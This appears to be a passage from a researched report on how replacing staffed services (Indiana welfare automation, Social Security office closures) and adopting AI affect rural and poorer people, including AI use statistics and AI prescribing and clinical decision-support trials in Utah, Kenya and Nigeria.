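| Usual time between renewals | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
| Enrolment after one year | 24% lower | 15% lower | 4% lower |
| Loss over three years among people who had been on all three programmes | 11.5% | 4.2% | 0.02% |
| Enrolment six years after the start | no difference | 3% lower (could be chance) | 2% lower |

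The third row of figures is the most informative because it covers people enrolled in all three programmes. They dropped out of cash aid far more than out of Medicaid. People on cash aid tend to be poorer than people on Medicaid and might have more trouble with any form, but that can't be the whole explanation when the same people are in both programmes. Wu and Meyer conclude that the burden of renewal explains most of the difference. Medicaid patients may also have had more help, since hospitals and doctors have a reason to get uninsured patients covered.

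#### Who dropped out

Economists have long argued about whether hassle in a welfare system is always bad. It saves funds for people who need them if it mainly deters those who don't need the money much, but it keeps money from people who need it if it mainly deters those who are ill or struggling. Wu and Meyer found both effects in Indiana, at different stages.

The system mostly kept out better-off applicants, but at renewal it mostly removed worse-off recipients. People who joined food aid in the automated counties had earlier incomes about 9% lower than those of comparable new recipients elsewhere, and were more often disabled. People who left food aid in those counties had earlier incomes 8% lower than those of comparable leavers elsewhere, and were less educated and more often disabled.

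This is because different people face each stage. Many first-time applicants have only a modest need and can give up without much harm. Many people renewing have relied on the programme for years, so a missed letter or a lost document is more likely to remove someone who cannot manage without it. Some of the people who dropped out probably were not entitled to help, because the share of food aid cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana compared with the country as a whole. Reducing overpayments was one of the state's aims, but it does not make up for losing so many of the neediest people at renewal.

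Losses were more clearly linked to poverty than to population size. Counties with above-average poverty lost a further 8 percentage points of their food aid enrolment. Counties with small populations also seemed to lose more, but that difference could be due to chance. The first 12 counties, which were mostly smaller places, had larger losses than those that followed, perhaps because they had the system for longer or had less warning of its faults.

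Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties four years after the system ended. Wu and Meyer leave the reason to later research. This is also their least certain finding, because the state introduced the system to whole groups of counties at a time. When they allowed for other things that counties in the same group might have in common, they could not rule out chance as an explanation for the Medicaid figures. The evidence for the fall in food aid and cash aid over the first three years is stronger.

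Several checks support the study's main result. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, hardly changed. Unemployment followed a similar path in both groups of counties, so the recession is an unlikely cause. Comparing Indiana's automated counties with counties across the state border gave almost the same result for food aid. But the study covers only one badly run system, and it cannot show how much of the harm came from losing a familiar caseworker and how much from the failures of an overloaded call centre. A system that answered calls reliably might have done much less damage.

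### When a Social Security office closed

The US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices between 2000 and 2014. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits, though other officials decide who qualifies. Applicants could still phone or visit another office, and those with enough work history could apply online. The closures therefore show what happens when a staffed office closes but the rest of the system remains.

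The agency does not disclose how it chose which offices to close, and those it closed were not typical. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, therefore compared areas whose nearest office closed with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Local conditions helped predict which offices closed but not when, so the areas that lost their offices later show roughly what would have happened in the other areas without a closure.

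After an office closed, disability applications from the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. Both declines lasted at least two years. The average area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 successful claims each quarter, so roughly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with a little over half of applications normally.

Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school, the largest fall of any education group, and by 5% among college graduates. They fell by only 3% among people with the most severe, permanent conditions, but by 34% among people whose claims the agency would have refused at first and approved on appeal. People in this last group have real but less obvious cases, and they have the most to gain from help with the forms.

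Online applications rose by 14% after a closure, but they had made up only about 7% of the total, so the increase replaced little of the loss. Until 2017, people could not apply online for the benefits meant for those with little or no work history. Claims for those benefits fell by about 14%, twice as much as claims for disability insurance, which people could make online. The online form may have limited the fall in disability insurance claims, although people with a work history also tend to be better off and better able to find other help.

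#### Queues mattered more than distance

When benefits offices closed, distance to the nearest counter mattered less than the railway closures suggested it might. Deshpande and Li found that a closure added ten minutes to the average drive and 37 minutes to the average trip by public transport, but distance explained only 4% of the fall in applications. They attributed 54% to congestion at the remaining offices, where waits rose by 36% and applications took longer to process, and 42% to the other costs of switching to an unfamiliar office.

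One reason is that most people deal with their local office by phone, so overworked staff affect them but a longer drive does not. When a neighbouring office closed, even areas that kept their own saw applications fall by 4.6% and successful claims by 9.3%. A study that looked only at places without an office would miss these losses.

The finding about distance may not hold in peripheral places. The agency was more likely to close an office that had others nearby, and Deshpande and Li left out areas with fewer than four applications a quarter. Where the next office is much further away, distance could matter far more than it did on average.

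Deshpande and Li also estimated the closures' costs and gains. The agency saved mainly on rent, because it usually offered staff jobs at other offices. The costs were lost benefits for people who qualified, extra time for applicants and longer waits for decisions. Under the agency's current rules for who deserves benefits, the costs were 5.4 times the gains, a net loss of $1.2 billion for all 118 closures. But someone who believes that only the most severely disabled should receive benefits would count many of the lost claims as savings and conclude that the closures did more good than harm.

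### Where going online helped, or made little difference

Online services can also bring specialist skill to people who live far from it. In *Defying Distance?*, Dahlstrand (2022) studied a Swedish online doctor service where patients saw whichever doctor was available. Some doctors were better than others at spotting who needed urgent care. Because chance largely determined who saw whom, Dahlstrand could estimate the effect of sending the riskiest patients to the doctors who were better at this, and found that avoidable hospital stays would fall by about 20%. A local clinic can offer only the doctors who work there, and the best doctors do not always work where illness is most common.

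The 20% is an estimate of what better matching could achieve within an online service. It does not show that online appointments are better than clinic visits, or that a village could safely lose its clinic. The gain also depends on who decides which patients see the best doctors. Dahlstrand found that sending the best doctors to the richest patients would lead to more avoidable hospital stays than matching at random, because the patients most at risk are often poor.

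*Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (Couture, Faber, Gu and Liu, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a national programme to bring online shopping to the Chinese countryside. The programme improved deliveries to villages and set up terminals where people could order goods and sell their own. The government hoped villagers would earn more by selling to the cities, but the trial found little sign of higher incomes. A minority of households saved money on what they bought, and these tended to be younger, richer and in more remote villages.

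The gains were modest for an ambitious programme, but they reached some of the places with the fewest shops. Most of the gains came from solving delivery problems, and extra efforts to adapt online shopping to rural customers added little. As with mobile banking, younger and better-off people benefited most. But in the Chinese villages, the programme did not take away a service that everyone else relied on.

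### What separated good outcomes from bad

Much of the difference comes from what people had before. The Chinese programme gave remote villages something they had lacked, so people who ignored it lost little. Indiana's families had been able to see a caseworker but were left with only the call centre. Mobile banking helped people who wanted it but hurt those who did not, because both groups had used the same branches.

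Capacity mattered as much as technology. Moving staff from a closed Social Security office to neighbouring offices did not prevent longer waits, and Indiana's phone lines could not handle the calls sent to them. Before closing offices, an operator can measure waits and unanswered calls and add staff. Replacement software that can take any number of calls at once may reduce the capacity shortage, but only for callers whose problems it can solve.

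The harm also depends on what happens when something goes wrong. A saver who cannot use an app may have to travel further or accept a slightly worse rate. In Indiana, an unanswered call or a lost page could end a family's food aid, and the family then had to reapply or appeal, which could take months. Frequent renewals gave the system more chances to fail. A state that automates renewals could make them less frequent, or keep paying people until someone has checked why a document is missing.

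The social cost of closing a Social Security office also depends on which office closes. Deshpande and Li calculated this cost for every office. Closing the offices the agency chose cost society less than closing the average office would have, but far more than closing the lowest-cost ones. According to testimony to Congress, the agency had not considered local economic conditions when it chose. Better choices would have reduced the $1.2 billion loss.

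Restoring staff seems to have helped, though the evidence is mostly timing. Food aid enrolment in Indiana's automated counties began to recover around July 2009, when IBM and the state agreed on a plan to correct the system. After ending the contract, the state kept some of the new technology but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where people could again meet a caseworker.

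## Who uses AI, and is the gap between city and country closing?

Indiana's welfare recipients first encountered the new system when they depended on it for food. People who already know a technology are better prepared when it replaces a clerk, so it matters where AI users live. The most detailed map of AI use comes from Microsoft, which sells AI services and collects data on how people use its software.

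*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 32.9% of people aged 15 to 64 in metropolitan counties were using AI tools in early 2026. The share was 21.8% in nonmetropolitan counties with 5,000 to 49,999 people living in towns, and 16.2% in rural counties, where fewer than 5,000 people live in towns. In Minnesota the gap was proportionally a little wider, with 28.4% in metropolitan counties and 13.1% in rural ones (Axios, 2026).

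Some cities also lag in AI use. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, use ranged from almost 40% in Washington, D.C., to just over 25% in Pittsburgh, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). Misra and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked areas are older industrial or slow-growing regions, which makes them economically peripheral though not rural. *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the highest rate of any county, 73.7%, was in Williamsburg, Virginia, a small college town where students explain much of the high rate.

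### How Microsoft made the map

Microsoft cannot count AI users directly, so the county figures are estimates from a statistical model. Misra and colleagues began with people who spent at least 90 minutes a month on Microsoft's products, mostly on desktops and laptops. They used internet addresses to place these people in counties and calculated the share who used a major AI service, including competitors such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

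Many small counties had too few such people to give a reliable share. The researchers therefore combined each county's own data with rates in neighbouring counties, a pattern common to the state, and the county's age mix and type (metropolitan, small urban or rural). In symbols:

logit(μ) = α + xβ + s + u + ε

Here μ is the share of AI users in the county, and logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ ÷ (1 − μ). α is the national baseline, xβ is the effect of age mix and county type, s is the state's effect, u is the neighbours' effect, and ε is leftover noise. A large county's estimate stays close to its own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, comes almost entirely from the other terms. The researchers then adjusted the estimates for how many residents have computers, smartphones and broadband, and scaled them so that the average matched Microsoft's national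 figure.

Microsoft therefore uses county type both to estimate AI use and to report it. The gap is still a finding, because the rural counties with enough data could have turned out like the cities. But for the counties with the least data, the model fills in a rate typical of similar places, so the 16.2% rests on fewer observations than the number of rural counties suggests. A remote county with unusually high use would be hard to spot.

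Misra and colleagues tested the model by removing one state at a time and predicting its counties from patterns in the rest of the country. The predictions differed from the full model's own estimates by two percentage points on average. The test covered only the 1,602 counties with the most data, about half of the total, and no independent county figures exist to check the map against.

Rural Americans are older and poorer on average, and both are associated with lower AI use. Juan Lavista Ferres, who runs the Microsoft lab behind the study, told Lichtenberg that "even controlling for all those factors, you still have a big gap." Misra and colleagues give no figure for that gap in their technical paper, so its size is unclear. After controlling for age, income and county type, they found higher AI use in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care,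 and lower use in those with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. Differences in jobs therefore probably explain some of the remaining rural gap, and a rural accountant may use AI as much as an urban one. That would be reassuring about work but much less so about services, because a retired farmer needs the benefits office even if AI was no use in farming.

Product data also miss people. Microsoft's raw data include few people whose only device is a phone, and adjusting for phone ownership gives only a guess at how they use their phones. The estimates also leave out everyone over 64, who make up much of the clientele of bank branches and pension offices. Surveys cover older people, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% ever used chatbots but only 23% of those aged 65 and over did.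 Chatbot use was 41% among people with lower incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. The survey's table of users by group has no row for rural residents, so it cannot be used to confirm Microsoft's figure.

Estimates of national AI use depend heavily on what is measured. In July 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* put the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool at 72%. Microsoft's figure for active users in the same season was 33%.

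### The rural trust gap

Rural Americans also trust AI less than urban Americans do. Axios reported in May 2026 that more than half of urban respondents, but fewer than 40% of rural ones, said AI was likely to act in the public interest, and gave this as part of the reason for the gap in use. The numbers match a Rutgers survey from October and November 2024, which Misra and colleagues cite. It found that 53% of urban and 38% of rural residents trusted AI (Search Engine Journal, *Who Trusts AI?*), counting people with "a fair amount" or "a great deal" of confidence (Schumann, Rutgers).

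By August 2026 overall confidence had barely changed, at 46%, but it had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Because rural areas lean Republican, this shift might have narrowed the rural gap, though a May 2026 survey suggests that the gap had not narrowed much by then. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that 48% of rural Americans did not trust AI at all, roughly double the urban share. The sample was only 1,048 adults, so the rural group was small. The figure was also 48% among people aged 65 and over, so part of the rural distrust may be due to age.

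Whether distrust keeps people from using AI is less clear. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%) and most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%). Americans took up AI quickly between 2024 and 2026 without becoming more confident in it. Laughlin found far more trust in ChatGPT in Nigeria and India than in the United States, although much smaller shares of Nigerians and Indians are online. Rural people who distrust AI may use it less, but a campaign to win their trust might not lead them to use it more.

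### Richer and poorer countries

Microsoft applies a similar measure to 147 economies, using the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and compares a richer "Global North" with a poorer "Global South". The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), its next report (Microsoft, 2026), and an account of the September release by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

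| Share of working-age people using AI | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this gap as widening. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly moved, and in the latest quarter use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South than in the North. The gap in points would probably widen early on even if the South were following the same path a few years behind, because a technology usually spreads slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. The gap starts to shrink only when growth in the North slows.

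On this measure, rural America's rate of AI use in early 2026 was 16.2%, close to the Global South's 15.4%. Metropolitan Americans were twice as likely as rural Americans to use AI, a larger ratio than that between the Global North and South.

People in poorer countries face obstacles to using AI that rural Americans mostly don't. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, partly because of the rural broadband gap. Language is another obstacle. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, AI use is low even after allowing for income and internet access. Misra and colleagues found considerable demand for AI among people in poorer countries who do get online.

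Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes scores that divide each place's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. The District of Columbia scored 3.82 in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, 1% more income per head went with 1.8% more use among American states and 0.7% more among countries, though the correlation was weaker among states. The kind of work people do also strongly predicts use. Across 101 countries, *The Delegation Divide* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between Claude use and the share of a country's work that people could hand to AI agents. Anthropic's models also rated which work was suitable, which may inflate the correlation.

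In a US Census Bureau survey of businesses, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Weighted by number of employees, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. It was 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Small towns have few employers like these, so rural firms probably trail, but the evidence by place is mostly about big cities. An analysis of earlier rounds of the survey, *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), found San Francisco, Seattle and Miami ahead of Atlanta, Chicago and New York.

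### Is the gap closing?

The case for optimism rests mainly on Anthropic's comparison of American states. In September 2025, Anthropic concluded that AI was spreading unevenly, as twentieth-century technologies had, but faster. Anthropic (2026) found in January that Claude use had become noticeably more even across states since its previous report. It calculated that if this continued, use per person would be equal across states in two to five years, whereas American farms had waited about half a century for electricity.

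Two months later, in March, Anthropic pushed back its forecast. Using data from a single week in February, it found that states were still converging but more slowly, and estimated that they would reach equal use in five to nine years, The Decoder reported. The same update showed the gap between countries widening. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of use, after adjusting for population, up from 45%.

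Five to nine years would still be very fast. But the estimate roughly doubled after one more round of data, so it is a weak basis for planning. Rural adoption of a technology has also fallen before, as when American farmers gave up their telephones.

The optimistic and pessimistic figures measure different things. Microsoft estimates how many people use AI at all, while Anthropic measures how much people use Claude. A few thousand programmers can raise a state's score even if its small towns gain no users, and Anthropic found that states with more computer and mathematical professionals used Claude more. Claude's users are also a minority, at most about one in ten American adults according to Gottfried and colleagues.

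State figures also can't show whether rural areas are catching up. Minnesota could catch up with Texas entirely through growth in AI use in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, while its rural counties stayed at less than half the metropolitan rate. Microsoft's county map would show this gap, but its first edition covers only one quarter, so it can't show change over time. According to Lichtenberg, Microsoft plans to update the data every three months.

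American states have probably been converging in AI use. The gap between richer and poorer countries has grown in percentage points, while the ratio between them has stayed about the same. Whether urban and rural areas are converging is unknown. Confident claims that AI is closing or widening the rural gap are usually based on the trend across states or across countries.

### What low use means when an office closes

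People who use AI less miss some of its potential benefits. In the Pew survey, three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. People may also get better at using AI with practice, which would leave those who start late behind in skill too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Axios that the people who "arguably need it the most" use it less, and conceded that the products were part of the problem.

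Low use also makes it harder for people to cope if the staffed service closes. Low use can keep an office open for a while, as it did for bank branches whose customers kept coming in, but only if the operator decides office by office. An agency that cuts staff because the country as a whole has moved online will also cut them in counties that haven't. Most people there will then have to learn the new system while waiting for money or a diagnosis, with fewer neighbours who can show them how.

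Many non-users have chosen not to use AI. Six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how as a major reason. Lack of interest is a good reason while people can still talk to a clerk, but not once the office closes. A survey taken before the closure will have counted these people as content without AI.

Chatbot use is still a weak measure of access to services. Microsoft's figures would miss a resident of Plaisir whose call to the town hall reaches an AI agent, and most people who reach Social Security's chatbot. They would count a student in Williamsburg who drafts essays with ChatGPT every day, though that student may be no closer to seeing a doctor. Pew found that the most common uses were searching for information and doing tasks at work, and that a quarter of adults or fewer sought medical advice from chatbots.

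A high rate of AI use can be a sign of poor services. If people in a remote county ask a chatbot about chest pain because the clinic has closed, the county's AI use rises as its access to care falls. Comparing countries by AI use has the same problem. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* points out that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into better public services. A more useful measure would record how often people in each place who needed something from a clinic, a bank or a benefits office got it, and how long it took.

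## Is AI filling gaps in rural services or replacing staff, and how well does it work there?

Rural health care in the United States offers the fullest answer so far, because federal officials are explicitly promoting AI there and states have billions of dollars to spend. But rural health care is also about to lose a much larger sum, so it can be hard to tell whether an AI tool is filling an existing gap or replacing a service that closed.

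### New money inside a law that cuts Medicaid

In July 2025 President Trump signed a budget law that will reduce federal Medicaid spending by an estimated $911 billion over ten years. Senators worried about the effect on rural hospitals, and just before the law passed Congress added the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion in grants between 2026 and 2030. According to *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF, rural areas will lose about $137 billion in federal Medicaid spending, so the grants could replace a little over a third of the loss. Nearly two-thirds of the total cuts come after 2030, when the grants will have ended.

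The consulting firm Manatt estimates that rural hospitals alone will lose $58 billion to Medicaid cuts over the decade, according to Roll Call's *Rural health fund falls short of estimated Medicaid cuts* (2025). The rural health fund is worth $50 billion, but hospitals will receive only part of it. Each year, a state may spend at most 15% of its award on payments for patient care, at most 20% on building repairs, and none on new buildings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme, does not want the grants to cover permanent running costs. Buying software fits these rules more easily than paying nurses' wages, although states can offer incentives to clinicians who commit to five years in a rural area.

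The law also requires CMS to divide half the money equally among the states, regardless of their rural population. In the first year Texas received $66 per rural resident and Rhode Island $6,305. States had less than two months to write their applications. CMS then missed its own deadline of 31 October 2026 for announcing the second year's awards, as Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith reported in *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health* (2026).

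### What officials propose and what states plan to buy

Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, said in early 2026 that the best way to help some rural communities would be "AI-based avatars", on-screen figures that talk with patients. According to NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026), he thought AI could multiply doctors' reach at least fivefold and suggested that robots could do ultrasound scans on pregnant women without a doctor looking at the image. CMS later told NPR that such tools should extend clinicians' reach and not replace them altogether. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care".

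Neither official has explained what would happen to existing staff. An avatar that takes a patient's history before the doctor comes in would assist the doctor. An avatar that treats depression would fill a gap in a county that has never had a therapist, but it would replace a service if the county had a therapist until last year and the clinic stopped advertising the post.

The states' own plans are more modest. KFF Health News reviewed them and found mostly software for paperwork, along with some tools that affect patients directly. The table groups the main examples by how each would affect the staffed service.

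| Planned use of AI | State | Effect on the staffed service | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribes that write up appointments | Vermont and others | Clinicians see the same patients with less typing | Assisting |
| Advice to ambulance crews on triage, routes and treatment | Mississippi | Crews still make the trip | Assisting |
| Searching for early signs of disease, or for patients at risk from their medicines | North Dakota, New Hampshire | Clinicians must still follow up | Assisting, or gap filling if nobody was checking |
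| Chatbots that coach patients between visits | Kentucky (exploring) | Adds contact with patients | Gap filling |
| Devices that monitor a foetus | Utah (interested) | Depends on whether a maternity clinic is in reach | Gap filling or replacing |
| Handling requests to renew prescriptions | Utah (interested) | Software takes over a task from clinicians | Replacing, for that task |

Most of the AI in the plans therefore assists staff. The hospital and clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, already use AI scribes, and surveys of clinicians before and after their introduction suggested that the scribes had reduced burnout. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology there, does not expect AI to replace people, but he also doubts that it can save enough money to keep a struggling rural hospital open.

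AI is only one of the things the states are buying. The programme's official page, *Rural Health Transformation (RHT) Program*, lists recent grants of $8.7 million for ambulances and medical equipment in Montana and $13 million for behavioural health care in South Dakota, including a mobile crisis service. More speculatively, Louisiana has set aside $20 million a year for five years to invest in rural health start-ups. More than 200 companies pitched for the money, according to *States Bet Big on Rural Health Startups, With a Silicon Valley Twist* (Tribble, 2026).

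None of the plans KFF Health News describes would close a service because software could do the work, but replacement could still happen indirectly. The programme lets states help hospitals "right size", which can mean dropping services they cannot sustain, and KFF names Montana as a state doing this. The same spending category covers telehealth, so a state could pay one consultant to advise a hospital on closing its ward and another to set up remote monitoring for the ward's former patients. Each grant would look reasonable on its own, and the state's progress report would present the monitoring as expanded access.

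Those reports may not reveal much. Many states' applications mention tracking AI adoption but not what happens afterwards, according to KFF Health News, which gives no exact count. Vermont's scribe grants require recipients to report how many clinicians and patients the tool serves, but not how much time it saves. Connecticut will track how often patient monitors give accurate alerts, Texas will require organisations to track cost savings, and Wisconsin lists patient outcomes as a possible measure. CMS has no reporting requirement specific to AI, though it is working on a form for overall outcomes. States also don't have to publish their reports, according to *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say* (Zionts, 2026).

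Adoption figures alone don't show whether AI filled a gap or replaced staff. A clinic that replaced its nurse with a chatbot and a clinic that offered a chatbot to people who had no nurse could both report 400 users. To distinguish them, we would need a record of what each clinic's staff did in the year before the grant.

### The comparison case when a hospital closes

More than 190 rural hospitals, about a tenth of the total, closed between 2005 and early 2024, according to KFF figures that NPR cites. For people who lived where a hospital had closed, the median distance to general inpatient care rose from 3.4 miles in 2012 to 23.9 miles in 2018, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Rural Hospital Closures* (2020). The median distance to treatment for alcohol or drug misuse rose from 5.5 to 44.6 miles.

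Rural hospital closures also appear to increase deaths. *Impact of Rural and Urban Hospital Closures on Inpatient Mortality* (Gujral and Basu, 2019) compared patients near California hospitals that closed between 1995 and 2011 with patients elsewhere, before and after the closures. Rural closures raised the share of patients who died in hospital by 0.46 percentage points, or 5.9%. Urban closures had no measurable effect, presumably because another hospital was close by. The estimate for rural closures could be too low because it leaves out people who died before reaching a hospital. It could also be too high if people with milder illnesses stopped making the longer trip, leaving a sicker group of patients in the data.

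Losing a service does not always harm health, however. Fischer, Royer and White (2024), in *Health Care Centralization*, studied more than 400 counties that lost their hospital maternity units. Mothers gave birth elsewhere, but the effects on their health and their babies' health were negligible or slightly positive. A likely reason is that most families, unlike heart attack patients, have months to plan, and the larger hospitals they travel to have more practice.

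This matters for judging AI because hardly anything in the states' plans would treat a heart attack. Mississippi's advice to ambulance crews comes closest, but the crews still need a hospital to take patients to. AI has more to offer where people are waiting for advice, a check-up or a routine decision. In Hot Springs, a South Dakota city of about 3,400 people with two small hospitals, residents drive at least an hour for more advanced care. But the six people KFF Health News interviewed there named cost, or long waits caused by staff shortages, as the biggest problem. Software might shorten some of those waits, but residents would still have to make the drive.

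### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI take over a medical decision. In January 2026 it agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). State and federal law do not ordinarily allow this. Utah waived its own rules, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

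The AI system in Utah's prescribing pilot can extend, for up to 90 days, a prescription that a licensed clinician has written. It cannot change a treatment, start a new one or handle addictive drugs. During the first phase, a physician checks every request. In the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to physicians, who agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered the rest overcautious.

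The software and the physician agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests. In about nine, the software did not handle a request that the physician thought it could have handled. In six or seven, it would have renewed the prescription while the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Those six or seven matter most, because in later phases nobody will check every renewal before it goes out. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none of the disagreements reported in the early months went beyond "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

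The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asks about a patient's swollen ankles, the physician has no reason to object. Having a doctor separately examine some of the same patients would be a better test.

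Utah's Medical Licensing Board has asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that a prescription renewal is also a chance to check for side effects and adjust the dose. In its April letter, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

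It is unclear whether the pilot fills a gap. Finding out would require knowing how many people would otherwise have run out of medicine, and how many of them live far from a clinic. Utah's AI office acknowledges that it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it scheduled most outcome measures, including effects on particular groups of patients, for later phases. The system only renews existing prescriptions, so it cannot help anyone who has not managed to see a clinician.

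In a newer pilot that goes further, Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions for mild acne through an app in September 2026 (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. Later, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. Mild acne is a sensible choice for a trial because mistakes are rarely dangerous, but rural patients are short of care for much more serious conditions, and good results with acne will not show how well such a system handles those.

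### How well AI works in rural clinics

Researchers have hardly studied whether AI is filling gaps in rural services or replacing staff, or how well it works there. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, screened 2,601 papers published between 2010 and April 2025 and found only 26 about AI in rural American health care. Twelve of those were about data systems rather than AI tools. The other 14 described predictive models, such as ones that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. Only four of the models were deployed, and two went through a clinical trial, one on managing the risk of heart disease and one on detecting early signs of diabetes. None of the 26 papers tested generative AI, the kind used in chatbots, scribes and avatars.

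Narrower reviews have also found little evidence. *AI-Enhanced Predictive Analytics to Optimize Tele-Oncology Implementation in Rural Settings*, a review of AI for remote cancer care, covered four original studies, mostly from single academic or well-resourced centres. *Representation of Rural Older Adults in AI for Health Research* covered 23 studies, and their most common topic was screening and prediction. In one of the 23, a robot let distant specialists carry out heart scans, and patients got care sooner. Like the Swedish online doctor service, the robot gave patients access to a human expert.

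There is more evidence from health care in general, but it has a similar weakness. Leading models now score higher than most physicians on structured tests of clinical reasoning, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated cases instead of real patients. ARISE, a research group led from Stanford and Harvard, reviewed the field in January 2026. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) summarises the review as finding that many claims of superhuman performance come from narrow tests that don't include the interruptions and incomplete information of everyday care. ARISE also found that few studies track what happens to patients.

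#### Two trials in African clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of an AI tool in 15 working clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, the Kenyan company that runs the clinics, conducted the trial with OpenAI, whose model the tool used. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a likely serious error. The trial covered 39,849 visits, and only some of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

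In the group with AI, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a trial would need to be much larger to detect a benefit to their health.

Another trial suggests that ratings based on written records may overstate the benefits of AI. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria received feedback from a language model on their treatment plans. The workers liked the feedback and changed their prescribing for more than half of patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the plans made with AI. But physicians on site, who examined the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. The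 feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections.

The Nigerian result suggests that AI can improve what a clinician writes down more than it improves the care, and that the Nairobi figures may be somewhat too high. It does not refute the Kenyan result, because the two trials differ in several ways. Language models have become much better at diagnosis since these trials, which should reduce errors of reasoning but will help less when the health worker never noticed a symptom.

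Penda's clinics are urban, but part of the result probably carries over to rural ones. Many of Penda's staff are not doctors and have no specialist on site, and a second opinion is worth more to someone who cannot easily get one. But the clinics also had electronic records for the tool to read, a dependable connection, laboratories, and a company team that worked to get clinicians to use the tool, all of which are harder to reproduce in rural areas. A rural health post with one nurse and a paper register would need most of these before the tool could give any warnings.

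### Why the same tool can do worse in a remote place

Developers mostly train and test medical AI on patients at large city hospitals. Rural patients are older on average and have different illnesses and exposures, so a model may have been trained on few people like them. Its average accuracy can be high even if it performs poorly for these patients. Brown and Davis note that common tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have varied in accuracy between sites even within one hospital system.

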